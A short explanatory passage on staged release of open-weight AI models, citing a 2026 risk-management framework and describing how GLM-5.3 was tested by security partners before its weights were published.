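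A provider that plans to release a model's weights could host the model first and run the long fine-tuning tests during that stage, while it can still decide to withhold the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend considering staged release because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They describe how the developer of GLM-5.3 let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights last.
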